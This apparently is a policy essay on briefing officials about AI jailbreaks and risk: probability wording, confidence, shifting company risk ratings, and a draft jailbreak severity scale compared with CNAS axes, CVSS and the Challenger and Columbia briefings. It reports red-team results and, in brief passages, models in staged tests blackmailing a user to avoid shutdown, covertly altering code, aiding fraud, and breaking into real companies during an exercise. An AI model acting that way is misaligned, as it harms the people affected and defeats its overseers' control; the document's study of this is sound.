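Suppose a minister must decide whether a department may use a model protected by the production version of Anthropic's classifiers. In the published test, testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts. The tester who found the vulnerability needed 30 hours.

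The minister doesn't need the 198,000, which sounds more reassuring than it should because so many of the attempts were probably alike. The rate per thousand has the same fault. "No universal jailbreak" would need a definition, and it might leave him thinking that nobody got through. These figures belong in the written note. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, also ask for the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and the uncertainty in the result. The minister could hear this:

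> Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get this model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of them, after 30 hours, got detailed answers to most of the test questions. Attackers now have automated tools that may work faster, so you should assume that somebody will get through, and you should not approve the model based on these safeguards alone.

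## Choosing words for likelihood, confidence and what actually happened

Testing can't answer some of an official's questions, such as whether a foreign government already has a jailbreak or whether someone will use it before morning. The briefer has to make a judgement and will usually express it with a word such as "possible" or "unlikely". Listeners attach very different probabilities to these words, often without anyone noticing.

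### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

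The board members had agreed on a sentence while still disagreeing about the risk. A joint statement from a developer, a government evaluator and a ministry could easily hide the same disagreement. As a quick check, each person can privately write down a numerical estimate of the risk before the group settles on a phrase.

Kent proposed a short scale: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%, each with a margin on either side. He kept "possible" for events to which nobody could attach odds, and he wanted writers never to modify it with words like "serious" or "barely". He also reminded readers that something "unlikely", meaning three to one against, still has a one in four chance of happening. A minister who would dismiss "it's unlikely that anyone has used the jailbreak" might take the risk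 more seriously if told "there is about a one in four chance that someone has".

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a percentage on phrases that express likelihood. They agreed fairly well on some phrases. For "probably", 90% of the analysts were within 10 points of 75%, the most common answer. For "unlikely", 80% were within 10 points of 20%. But only about half came that close to each other on "possibly", and most answers for "serious possibility" ranged from 25% to 95%.

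Wark found that analysts mostly took "may" to mean about an even chance, so "attackers may have copied the method" can sound like 50% when the briefer only means that nobody has ruled it out. The most common reading of "many" was "10 to 1,000", and 40% of the analysts refused to put a number on it. If the logs show 12 suspicious accounts, the briefer should write "12 suspicious accounts" instead of "many".

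Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought his scale gave language a false precision. He admitted they had one good argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will take only a general impression from a carefully chosen word. This is a reason to give the number itself rather than rely on a special vocabulary.

### Putting the number beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, publishes definitions of its probability words. For example, "very likely" means a chance above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and two colleagues tested how the public understood the words in the panel's 2007 report and found that many people misread them even with the definitions available.

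The researchers later repeated the work with 25 groups in 24 countries, using 17 languages. People generally took the panel's words to mean something closer to 50% than its scientists intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely than the panel meant. When the researchers printed the range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", people's answers moved closer to the official meaning and differed less between countries and languages. Fordham University reports that adding the range doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words.

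Even with the figures in front of them, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the panel's definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the study for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that people's opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers. An earlier American experiment had found that interpretations varied with ideology and with views on climate change. An official who distrusts an AI company may likewise take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than an official who trusts it would, although these studies tested members of the public and had nothing to do with AI.

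The range also has to appear where the reader needs it, because a glossary at the front of a document helps little. Budescu (2016) suggested that the panel let authors narrow the standard range when their data justify it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)" instead of using a default of 60% to 85%. A briefer can do the same in speech by saying, "It's unlikely, and by that I mean about a 20% to 30% chance."

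### Two official scales

American and British intelligence analysts each have a standard vocabulary for likelihood. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets writing standards for the US intelligence agencies, contains the American one. The British one is the probability yardstick, from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| US directive | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
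|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The UK scale leaves gaps between its ranges, so analysts don't have to argue over whether a risk is 20% or 21%. The two scales mostly agree, but a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK one. An American and a British evaluator could test the same model, reach the same estimate, and give their officials advice that sounds opposite. The US meaning of "unlikely" also extends well above the 10% to 30% that Wark's respondents broadly agreed on, so officials who have never read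 the directive are likely to underestimate a 40% risk described that way.

Both scales are also too coarse at the bottom for some AI risks. "Remote" covers a 1 in 20 chance and, on the British scale, also a 1 in 10,000 chance. Those two chances of an attack on a hospital network call for very different responses, and officials need a number to tell them apart.

### The costs of asking for numbers

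In survey experiments by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, national security professionals judging a proposed action were less willing to support risky actions when they received probabilities as numbers rather than words. They were also more willing to gather further information first (*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, 2017). Officials sometimes resist numerical estimates because they think numbers will make people reckless, and these results are evidence against that concern.

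When the professionals had to make the estimates themselves, however, giving numbers made them more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among those whose judgement was worst to begin with. The researchers thought training might correct this. Until a briefer has had such training, a range from several people is safer than one person's figure, particularly if the official has just asked for a percentage over the phone.

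The greater caution that numbers encourage isn't always an advantage. Leaving a jailbroken model on and switching it off are both risky, and it isn't obvious which one officials would be less likely to choose if given numbers. An official who wants more information may also let an attack continue while waiting for it.

### Likelihood and confidence

The chance that a tossed coin lands heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give the home side a 50% chance of winning. The likelihood is the same, but only the football estimate could change with more information, such as from an hour's reading. The two estimates differ in confidence, which describes how good the evidence behind an estimate is.

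An official needs to know both how likely something is and how confident the briefer is in that estimate. If the briefer thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers have a jailbreak, and has spent three weeks examining the evidence, the official may as well decide now. If the 20% is a guess from the first hour, the official may want to choose a measure that is easy to reverse and ask for a better estimate tomorrow.

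Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend giving a probability and grading the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. When knowledge is limited, they prefer to give a range and compare it with something familiar. For example, a 25% to 50% chance lies between the chance of getting two heads in a row when tossing a coin and the chance of getting heads on one toss. They drew this advice from risk research and did not test it on officials. In the studies of AI hiring tools that they reviewed, 75% of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

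"We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is hard to follow because "high" suggests a large chance and "unlikely" a small one. The US directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It is clearer to replace the confidence label with the reason for it: "There is about a 20% chance that attackers have this, but we have only checked one day of logs."

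Doubting the evidence for a low risk is different from believing that the risk is high. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk from models automating research and development as "very low". In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating. This conclusion does not mean that METR thinks the risk is high.

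### The rating that changed in August 2026

Anthropic's next Risk Report, on August 14, raised another rating from "very low" to "low". The rating was for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model with access to important systems would tamper with them on its own initiative and help cause a catastrophe. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again attributed the change to increased uncertainty. Its arguments still supported "very low", but it chose the more conservative rating, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also reported.

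Headlines and summaries left out much of that explanation. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) implied that the danger itself had grown, although the article said the company still considered it low and linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the document, said the rating had "moved up in severity". *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, went furthest, stating that Anthropic was withholding an internal model because of these concerns. Anthropic had told Axios that the model was one of many experimental versions it never meant to release.

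Officials can't tell from the word "low" alone whether the risk went up or the company is less sure. An official who hears that the risk went up will want to know what has become more dangerous and whether to restrict it, while one who hears that the company is less sure might ask for more testing or for outside reviewers to see the evidence.

Greater uncertainty can still be a good reason to raise a rating. To use invented numbers, suppose a company is sure that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000. Then an incident makes it think there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood its model and the true figure is 1 in 20. The most likely figure is still 1 in 1,000, but the average is now 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, nearly six times as high. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the new rating for this kind of reason. He also doubted that Anthropic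 would notice serious misbehaviour, because it had missed the break-ins during its own tests until OpenAI's incident prompted it to look.

The labels were already hard to interpret before August. In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* called the risk "very low but not negligible", which Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported as low but not negligible. In April, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The label therefore stayed the same although the company thought the risk had risen, then changed in August although the company's main arguments still supported the old label. Anthropic also mixed up the labels itself. On June 25, while the government was still restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company corrected the summary of their system card from "low" to "very low".

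None of these labels has a percentage attached. Anthropic defines the risk as expected catastrophic harm after safeguards, which combines how probable a disaster is with how bad it would be. The rating also covers less than an official might assume. Mowshowitz notes that it leaves out honest mistakes by a model, and that cyberattacks are not among the main threats the company assessed. Anthropic could have told an official:

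> Our main arguments still point to a very low risk that our models will sabotage important systems on their own. We are less sure of those arguments after the recent hacking incidents in our tests and OpenAI's, so we now rate the risk "low". This rating does not cover the risk of people using our models for cyberattacks.

### Thought experiment, staged test or real event

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and said, "We were training it in simulation." He said its human operator sometimes told it not to attack, which cost it points, so it killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator was using to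 stop it.

News outlets spread the story around the world at the start of June. An Air Force spokesperson told Insider that the service had run no such simulation and that the colonel's remarks seemed to be anecdotal. The society then updated its summary, and Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he added.

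Nothing in Hamilton's original wording would have warned a listener that the test hadn't happened. He used the past tense and included details like the tower, and "simulation" normally means somebody ran a program. But his argument didn't depend on the test having happened, because a system that learns by earning points can find harmful ways to earn them. He could have begun with "Suppose we trained a drone" and made the same point. An official who repeated the false version to colleagues would have had to take it back, and might then have dismissed the real problem as well.

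People can also make the opposite mistake of treating a staged test as fiction. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put real models into invented workplaces. In their earlier tests, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and in later tests, agents covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud. The victims were imaginary, but the models did produce the blackmail and the altered code. These tests show what a model can do in a situation researchers designed, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

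A staged test can also turn into a real event, as in the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026. Saying that those incidents "happened in a test" is true but badly misleading. The briefer can avoid this by saying first whether a model ran and whether anyone outside the test was affected. In the drone case, no model ran and no one outside the test was affected.

### Words that mislead

Technical people often use ordinary words, such as "narrow", in special senses. When Anthropic wrote that its models' actions in the July incidents "remained within a narrow scope", it meant that the models had kept trying to solve the exercise. Few officials would call those actions narrow, because the models had also broken into real companies.

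| Term | Likely misreading | Better wording, if true |
|---|---|---|
| "Escaped" | The model has copied itself somewhere and is still loose | "During a test, the model got onto the internet and broke into one company. We have shut it down, and it did not copy itself." |
| "Narrow" | The problem is minor | "This method works only for finding flaws in software. Other public models will do the same without it." |
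| "Vulnerable" | Somebody is attacking it now | "Our testers got past the safeguards in six hours. We have checked this week's logs and found no sign that anyone else has." |
| "Safe" | Nothing can go wrong | "We tested for help with biological weapons and found none. We have not tested for cyberattacks." |

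## Rating severity on a scale

Words like "narrow" and "vulnerable" change meaning as people repeat them. One way to avoid this is to agree on a severity scale beforehand. A scale reduces a technical finding to a level, such as 3 out of 4, that an aide can pass on by telephone without understanding the finding. It also lets people decide in advance what each level should trigger. A ministry might agree that its staff will wake the minister for a 3 but leave a 1 until morning.

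CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea* proposes a severity scale for cyberattacks, partly to support political decisions about holding attackers accountable and partly so that allies can judge attacks by common criteria. Jailbreaks had no agreed scale in June 2026, so the US government and Anthropic had to argue about Fable 5 without shared criteria.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

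In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic is working on the draft with members of Project Glasswing, the trusted organisations that use Mythos for defence.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so a 4 is much more than twice as bad as a 2. To use an invented figure, if each level were five times as serious as the one below, a 4 would be 25 times as bad as a 2.

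The scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? The top score, 4, is for output that matches a specialist's work or greatly speeds up specialists, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works.
- **Breadth:** How many targets, tasks or types of attack does the same technique work on? If it works on only one software flaw, it scores 0.
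- **Ease of weaponization:** Once somebody has the technique, how much work does it take to produce a real attack? A single prompt that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability:** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a middle step for techniques that ordinary red-teaming would find.

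Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting AI models. A jailbreak could help hackers a great deal but still require an expert in AI models to use it.

If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores, and the total gives an initial level. The scorer may raise that level but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output grave enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another.

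Mitchell describes the examples at both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates a 4, while a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates a 0.

So far Anthropic has named a response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that somebody is using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft doesn't commit any government to act at any level, so an official who wants a level to trigger government action will have to write that rule separately.

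### Why a rating needs a date

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a free logging tool that a huge number of programs used. An attacker could take over a computer by getting one of those programs to record a specially written line of text.

Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as severe if it had let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. If a jailbreak let a model find the same flaw today, the capability gain and the severity level would both be 0, because every scanner already detects it.

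A severity rating can fall without anyone fixing anything. It can also rise without any change in the model, because the discoverability score goes from 0 to the maximum if somebody posts a confidential technique online. A briefer who reports a rating should include the date it was made.

It makes sense to lower the severity rating for finding flaws as the tools spread, because defenders get them too. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also notes that a capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

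Scoring a failure against what is already available makes less sense when the capability that has spread mainly helps attackers. Suppose people have jailbroken five companies' models into writing working ransomware, and somebody does the same to a sixth. The sixth jailbreak adds little to what criminals can already get, so a scorer could give it a 0, even though the public is in more danger than when the first one appeared. "Level 0" means "no worse than what is already available", but an official could easily take it to mean "harmless".

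Developers have not agreed on what counts as already available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question.

### The CNAS axes

On June 26, four days before Anthropic first outlined its criteria, CNAS proposed that the government judge jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. The two schemes overlap, but each covers something the other lacks.

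| Question | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give attackers something dangerous that they couldn't get elsewhere? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How much does it work on? | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Universality, across all subjects |
| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work is left for the attacker? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
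| Does it work for long tasks that an agent carries out? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth ranges from a single exchange, to a longer conversation, to an agent working for a long time. By that measure, the AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 became more severe once it worked for agents' tasks as well as single exchanges. On the CJS scale, that change would matter only if it affected another score, for example by leaving the attacker less to do. An official would still want to know, because an agent may be able to carry out an attack as well as explain it.

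Universality also covers jailbreaks that work in more than one field. If a technique got a model to help with both hacking and biological weapons, the CJS scale would count only the hacking.

CJS has the clear advantage of producing a level. CNAS doesn't score its four axes, so two assessors could agree on all of them and still disagree about how bad the jailbreak is overall. They would also have to relay four answers by telephone instead of one.

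### Scoring the Amazon finding twice

This illustration applies the scale to the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, based on what each side has said in public.

| Axis | On Anthropic's facts | On the officials' facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker public models produced the same results | 4, because the jailbreak gave access to the abilities of Mythos |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, because the safeguards could be "stripped away" |
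| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Uncertain, because officials have not described the work involved |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low if only Amazon had the technique, higher if other companies found it too |
| Level | CJS-0 | Well above 0, with the exact level depending on the uncertain scores |

The jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain because Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the jailbreak did give people those abilities, a lower score would be hard to justify.

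CNAS mentions reports, which received little attention in June, that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5. The discoverability score depends on this detail because if the researchers had each found the same technique within days of the release, criminals could probably have found it too.

But if Anthropic's account is correct, none of this matters, because the scoring stops at the first axis. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether the technique could get Fable 5 to do something that other public models couldn't. Anthropic's comparison covered only the software Amazon tested, so to settle it, somebody would still have to try the technique on targets that weaker models are known to fail on.

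An official who had the scale on June 12 could have asked Amodei for that test. The test would have taken more than 90 minutes, but running it would have been a better use of the following days than arguing about whether the jailbreak was "narrow".

The scale also favours Anthropic's side in one respect, because it has no axis for the officials' worry about how quickly somebody had got close to Mythos. CNAS likewise puts already available capabilities at the low end of its "unlocks" axis, so Anthropic is not alone in measuring risk this way. Still, an official who agrees to use the scale has largely accepted that approach to risk.

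### Lessons from software flaws

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, as a precedent. Security teams have used it for about two decades to score software flaws from 0 to 10, and it has given them a common language.

CVSS has not given its users consistent scores. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they disagreed about parts of the score even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up, 59 participants rescored flaws from the first survey, and 68% gave a different severity rating. The CJS axes also call for a lot of judgement, so if a company rates a jailbreak 2 and an evaluator rates it 3, the difference may not mean much. The briefer should compare their scores on each axis before telling an official that the company and the evaluator disagree.

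CVSS also measures how bad a flaw could be, not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework that accounts for whether attackers are using a flaw and how exposed the affected system is.

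A CJS level has much the same gap. Discoverability covers whether attackers could get a technique, but not whether they have used it. The level also leaves out what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on its own on a company's live systems. The same jailbreak might embarrass a company running the chatbot but shut down one running the other model. A briefer should therefore add whether anyone is using the jailbreak and what the affected model can reach.

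### What happened to the rating at Fukushima

Nuclear regulators rate accidents on an international scale from 1 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. On March 18, 2011, a week after a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident a 5. On April 12 it raised the rating to 7, which only the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had received before.

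The regulator raised the rating after estimating how much radioactive material had reached the air. Most of it had escaped in March, so the accident had not become a hundred times worse in those 25 days. The estimate was about a tenth of the release at Chernobyl, but both accidents were rated 7 because the scale has no higher level.

An official who heard only "it was a 5 and now it's a 7" could reasonably have thought the emergency was getting out of control. The same could happen with a jailbreak that a company rates 1 on Friday and 3 on Monday. As with Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" in August, the briefer needs to say whether the danger has grown or the team has learned more about it. It also helps to call the first rating provisional and say when the team will review it, so that a later change doesn't look like a cover-up.

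### Who does the grading

Anthropic has not said who would settle a disagreement over a CJS score, so in practice a developer can grade jailbreaks of its own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object that developers have a reason to grade low, since they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and reports that these developers listen to its findings but dispute the severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

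Sometimes nobody rates a jailbreak's severity. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the developer xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The CJS rule against lowering a level gives limited protection, because a developer can still give a low score on one of the axes. Capability gain is the obvious choice, since a 0 there ends the scoring. Publishing the criteria is still better than grading in private, because outsiders can challenge a particular score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft and want other developers to join. They would also let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

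In the longer term, they propose a clearing house that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them all the same way, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Researchers could publish after developers had a limited time to make repairs. The clearing house would be modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process, though developers don't have to take part.

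A clearing house would help officials grade failures consistently, but more basically, it would help them hear about failures at all. Officials heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive, but many testers would not have been free to tell them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the confidentiality agreements in most reporting programmes prevent researchers from informing governments, but Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement.

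CNAS wants two government agencies, CAISI and the NSA, to run a permanent process for reproducing each reported jailbreak, trying variations, testing it on other companies' models and rating its severity. That process would include most of the testing that was missing in June. However, a company in Anthropic's position might not accept the agencies as neutral, because both were involved in the June dispute and CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order.

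The UK has a more independent system for rating cyberattacks. CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale* describes the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit that rates major events from 1 to 5. A former head of the country's National Cyber Security Centre chairs the nonprofit's technical committee. The nonprofit's founders include an insurer, which may have an interest in how an event is classified, but the companies under attack don't choose the rating.

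None of these bodies could grade a new jailbreak in its first hour. The developer's score will usually come first, and an official can use it as long as the briefer says it came from the developer. An evaluator with time to check only one thing should check capability gain.

### Two jailbreaks with the same total

Adding up the scores can also hide important differences. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4 and two jailbreaks get the following made-up scores.

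| Axis | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 4 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

Both totals give the same initial level. Jailbreak A is extremely powerful, but only one trusted team knows about it, so the official mainly needs to keep it secret until the developer can fix it. Jailbreak B gives attackers little help, but anyone can find it online and use it, so secrecy is no longer possible and the official may need to warn the likely targets tonight.

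A severity level summarizes scores on several axes, and an aide briefed by telephone may not have the written report that lists them in full. The briefer can avoid most of this problem by giving the level together with the one or two axes that account for it.

### What has changed since July

Anthropic's scale was still an "early draft" at the end of November 2026. Ferreira (2026) had reported on November 10, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, that the Frontier Model Forum was proposing its own CVSS-style system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that the Forum built on Anthropic's draft.

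If the Forum's members adopt a single scale, officials will be able to compare ratings from different companies, though the industry will have designed the scale. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an outside body maintain it, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, and Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would go further and have government agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Those levels would apply to whole models, so officials would still need a way to rate a particular jailbreak.

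Several scales are currently in use or proposed, and their maximums differ. The score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* runs from 0 to 10 and covers how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, how easily it adapts to different subjects, and how dangerous its output is. A 4 is below the middle of that scale but is the worst possible score on Anthropic's, so an official who hears "it's a 4" over the phone can't tell how severe the failure is without knowing which scale was used.

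A briefer reporting an invented jailbreak could say:

> This jailbreak is provisionally a 3 out of 4 on Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale, as of six this evening. The company scored it, and nobody outside it has checked the rating. It rates a 3 mainly because it lets the model find software flaws that no other public model can. Only the team that reported it is known to have the method, and we have seen no sign of anyone using it. We will review the rating at ten tomorrow, or sooner if the method appears online.

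## Showing the failure with charts, transcripts and demonstrations

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, had a few hours to persuade NASA that the next morning would be too cold to launch Challenger. In 1982 NASA had given the rockets' joints its severity rating for parts whose failure would kill the crew, but it then waived the rating and kept flying. The engineers had to show officials the danger itself, so they faxed NASA 13 charts.

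### The Challenger charts

Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so on a cold morning the rings might not close the gap before hot gas blew past them. The forecast for the launch was 26°F to 29°F.

Edward Tufte shows in *Visual Explanations* that none of the charts Thiokol's engineers used to argue against launching Challenger plotted O-ring damage against temperature. The chart of past damage gave no temperatures. The chart of temperatures listed four rockets test-fired on the ground and only two of the 24 earlier launches, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. On both launches, soot showed that gas had got past an O-ring. "We had blow-by on the hottest motor and on the coldest motor," one engineer said, and anyone who saw only those two launches could reasonably doubt that cold mattered. A senior NASA official said he was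 "appalled" by the advice not to launch. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger exploded 73 seconds after ignition, killing all seven people aboard.

Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, later put all 24 launches in order of temperature.

| Temperature | Launches | O-ring damage, heating or soot | No trouble | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 66°F | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
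| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 16 | 1 |

The seven launches with trouble took place at 53°F to 75°F, so viewed alone they make trouble look possible in almost any weather. Adding the 16 launches without trouble reveals a link to cold, because all of them took place at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest launches all had trouble. Tufte's graph also extends down to 29°F, so a reader can see the wide gap between the forecast temperature and the coldest previous launch.

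After the Challenger accident, two members of the investigating commission's staff drew a graph of only the seven troubled launches. Many textbooks wrongly print it as the graph that misled NASA. The night before the accident, the engineers had presented even less evidence, with temperatures for only two launches.

Tufte believes that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing the full graph. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) reply that the engineers could not have drawn it. The engineers knew the O-ring temperature for only two launches. Roger Boisjoly, who was one of them, had asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received none of it. He knew what data the engineers had that night, but he was also defending his own conduct.

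Robison and colleagues also say that Tufte misunderstood the argument. The engineers argued that NASA should not launch so far outside the conditions it had already flown in, but they did not claim to have proved that cold caused the damage. They also knew that the soot from the 53°F launch was jet black and covered far more of the joint than the light grey soot from the 75°F launch. In a laboratory test, an O-ring lost contact with its sealing surface for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F.

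Their last objection is that Tufte mixed air temperatures with calculated O-ring temperatures. On one launch, the rings were at 53°F because the shuttle had stood in the cold for days, but the air had warmed to 64°F by then. If that launch were plotted at 64°F, all four launches below 66°F would still have had trouble. But the worst damage would no longer be at the coldest temperature, so Tufte's graph would look less dramatic.

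Robison and colleagues argue convincingly that the engineers were not to blame for leaving out temperature data they had requested and never received. They accept that the presentation could have been better. The engineers could have listed all 24 launches, left 22 temperatures blank and noted that they had requested the missing data. NASA would then have seen that nobody had checked whether cold mattered, rather than just two launches that seemed to give conflicting evidence about it.

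A chart of jailbreaks needs to include the failed attempts for the same reason. Suppose seven jailbreaks worked, in conversations of 5 to 60 messages, and nearly all the failed attempts were in short conversations. An official who saw only the successes would think length made no difference. Adding the failures would show that jailbreaks work more often in longer conversations.

### The Columbia slide

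In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage to its heat-resistant tiles. They presented the results on slides, one of which appears in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

The slide's title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could easily take this to mean that the real damage was probably less than predicted, but it referred to the choice of test models. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The foam was therefore 640 times larger than anything used to calibrate Crater, and the reader had to do the division. (Later analysis put the figure at 400.)

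The engineers had spread 11 short sentences over six levels of headings and bullets, with the comparison of sizes at the bottom. They also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for effects that ranged from barely detectable to fatal. The board, drawing on an analysis by Tufte, found it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, and the mission's managers then spent three minutes on the subject at their own meeting. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven crew members died.

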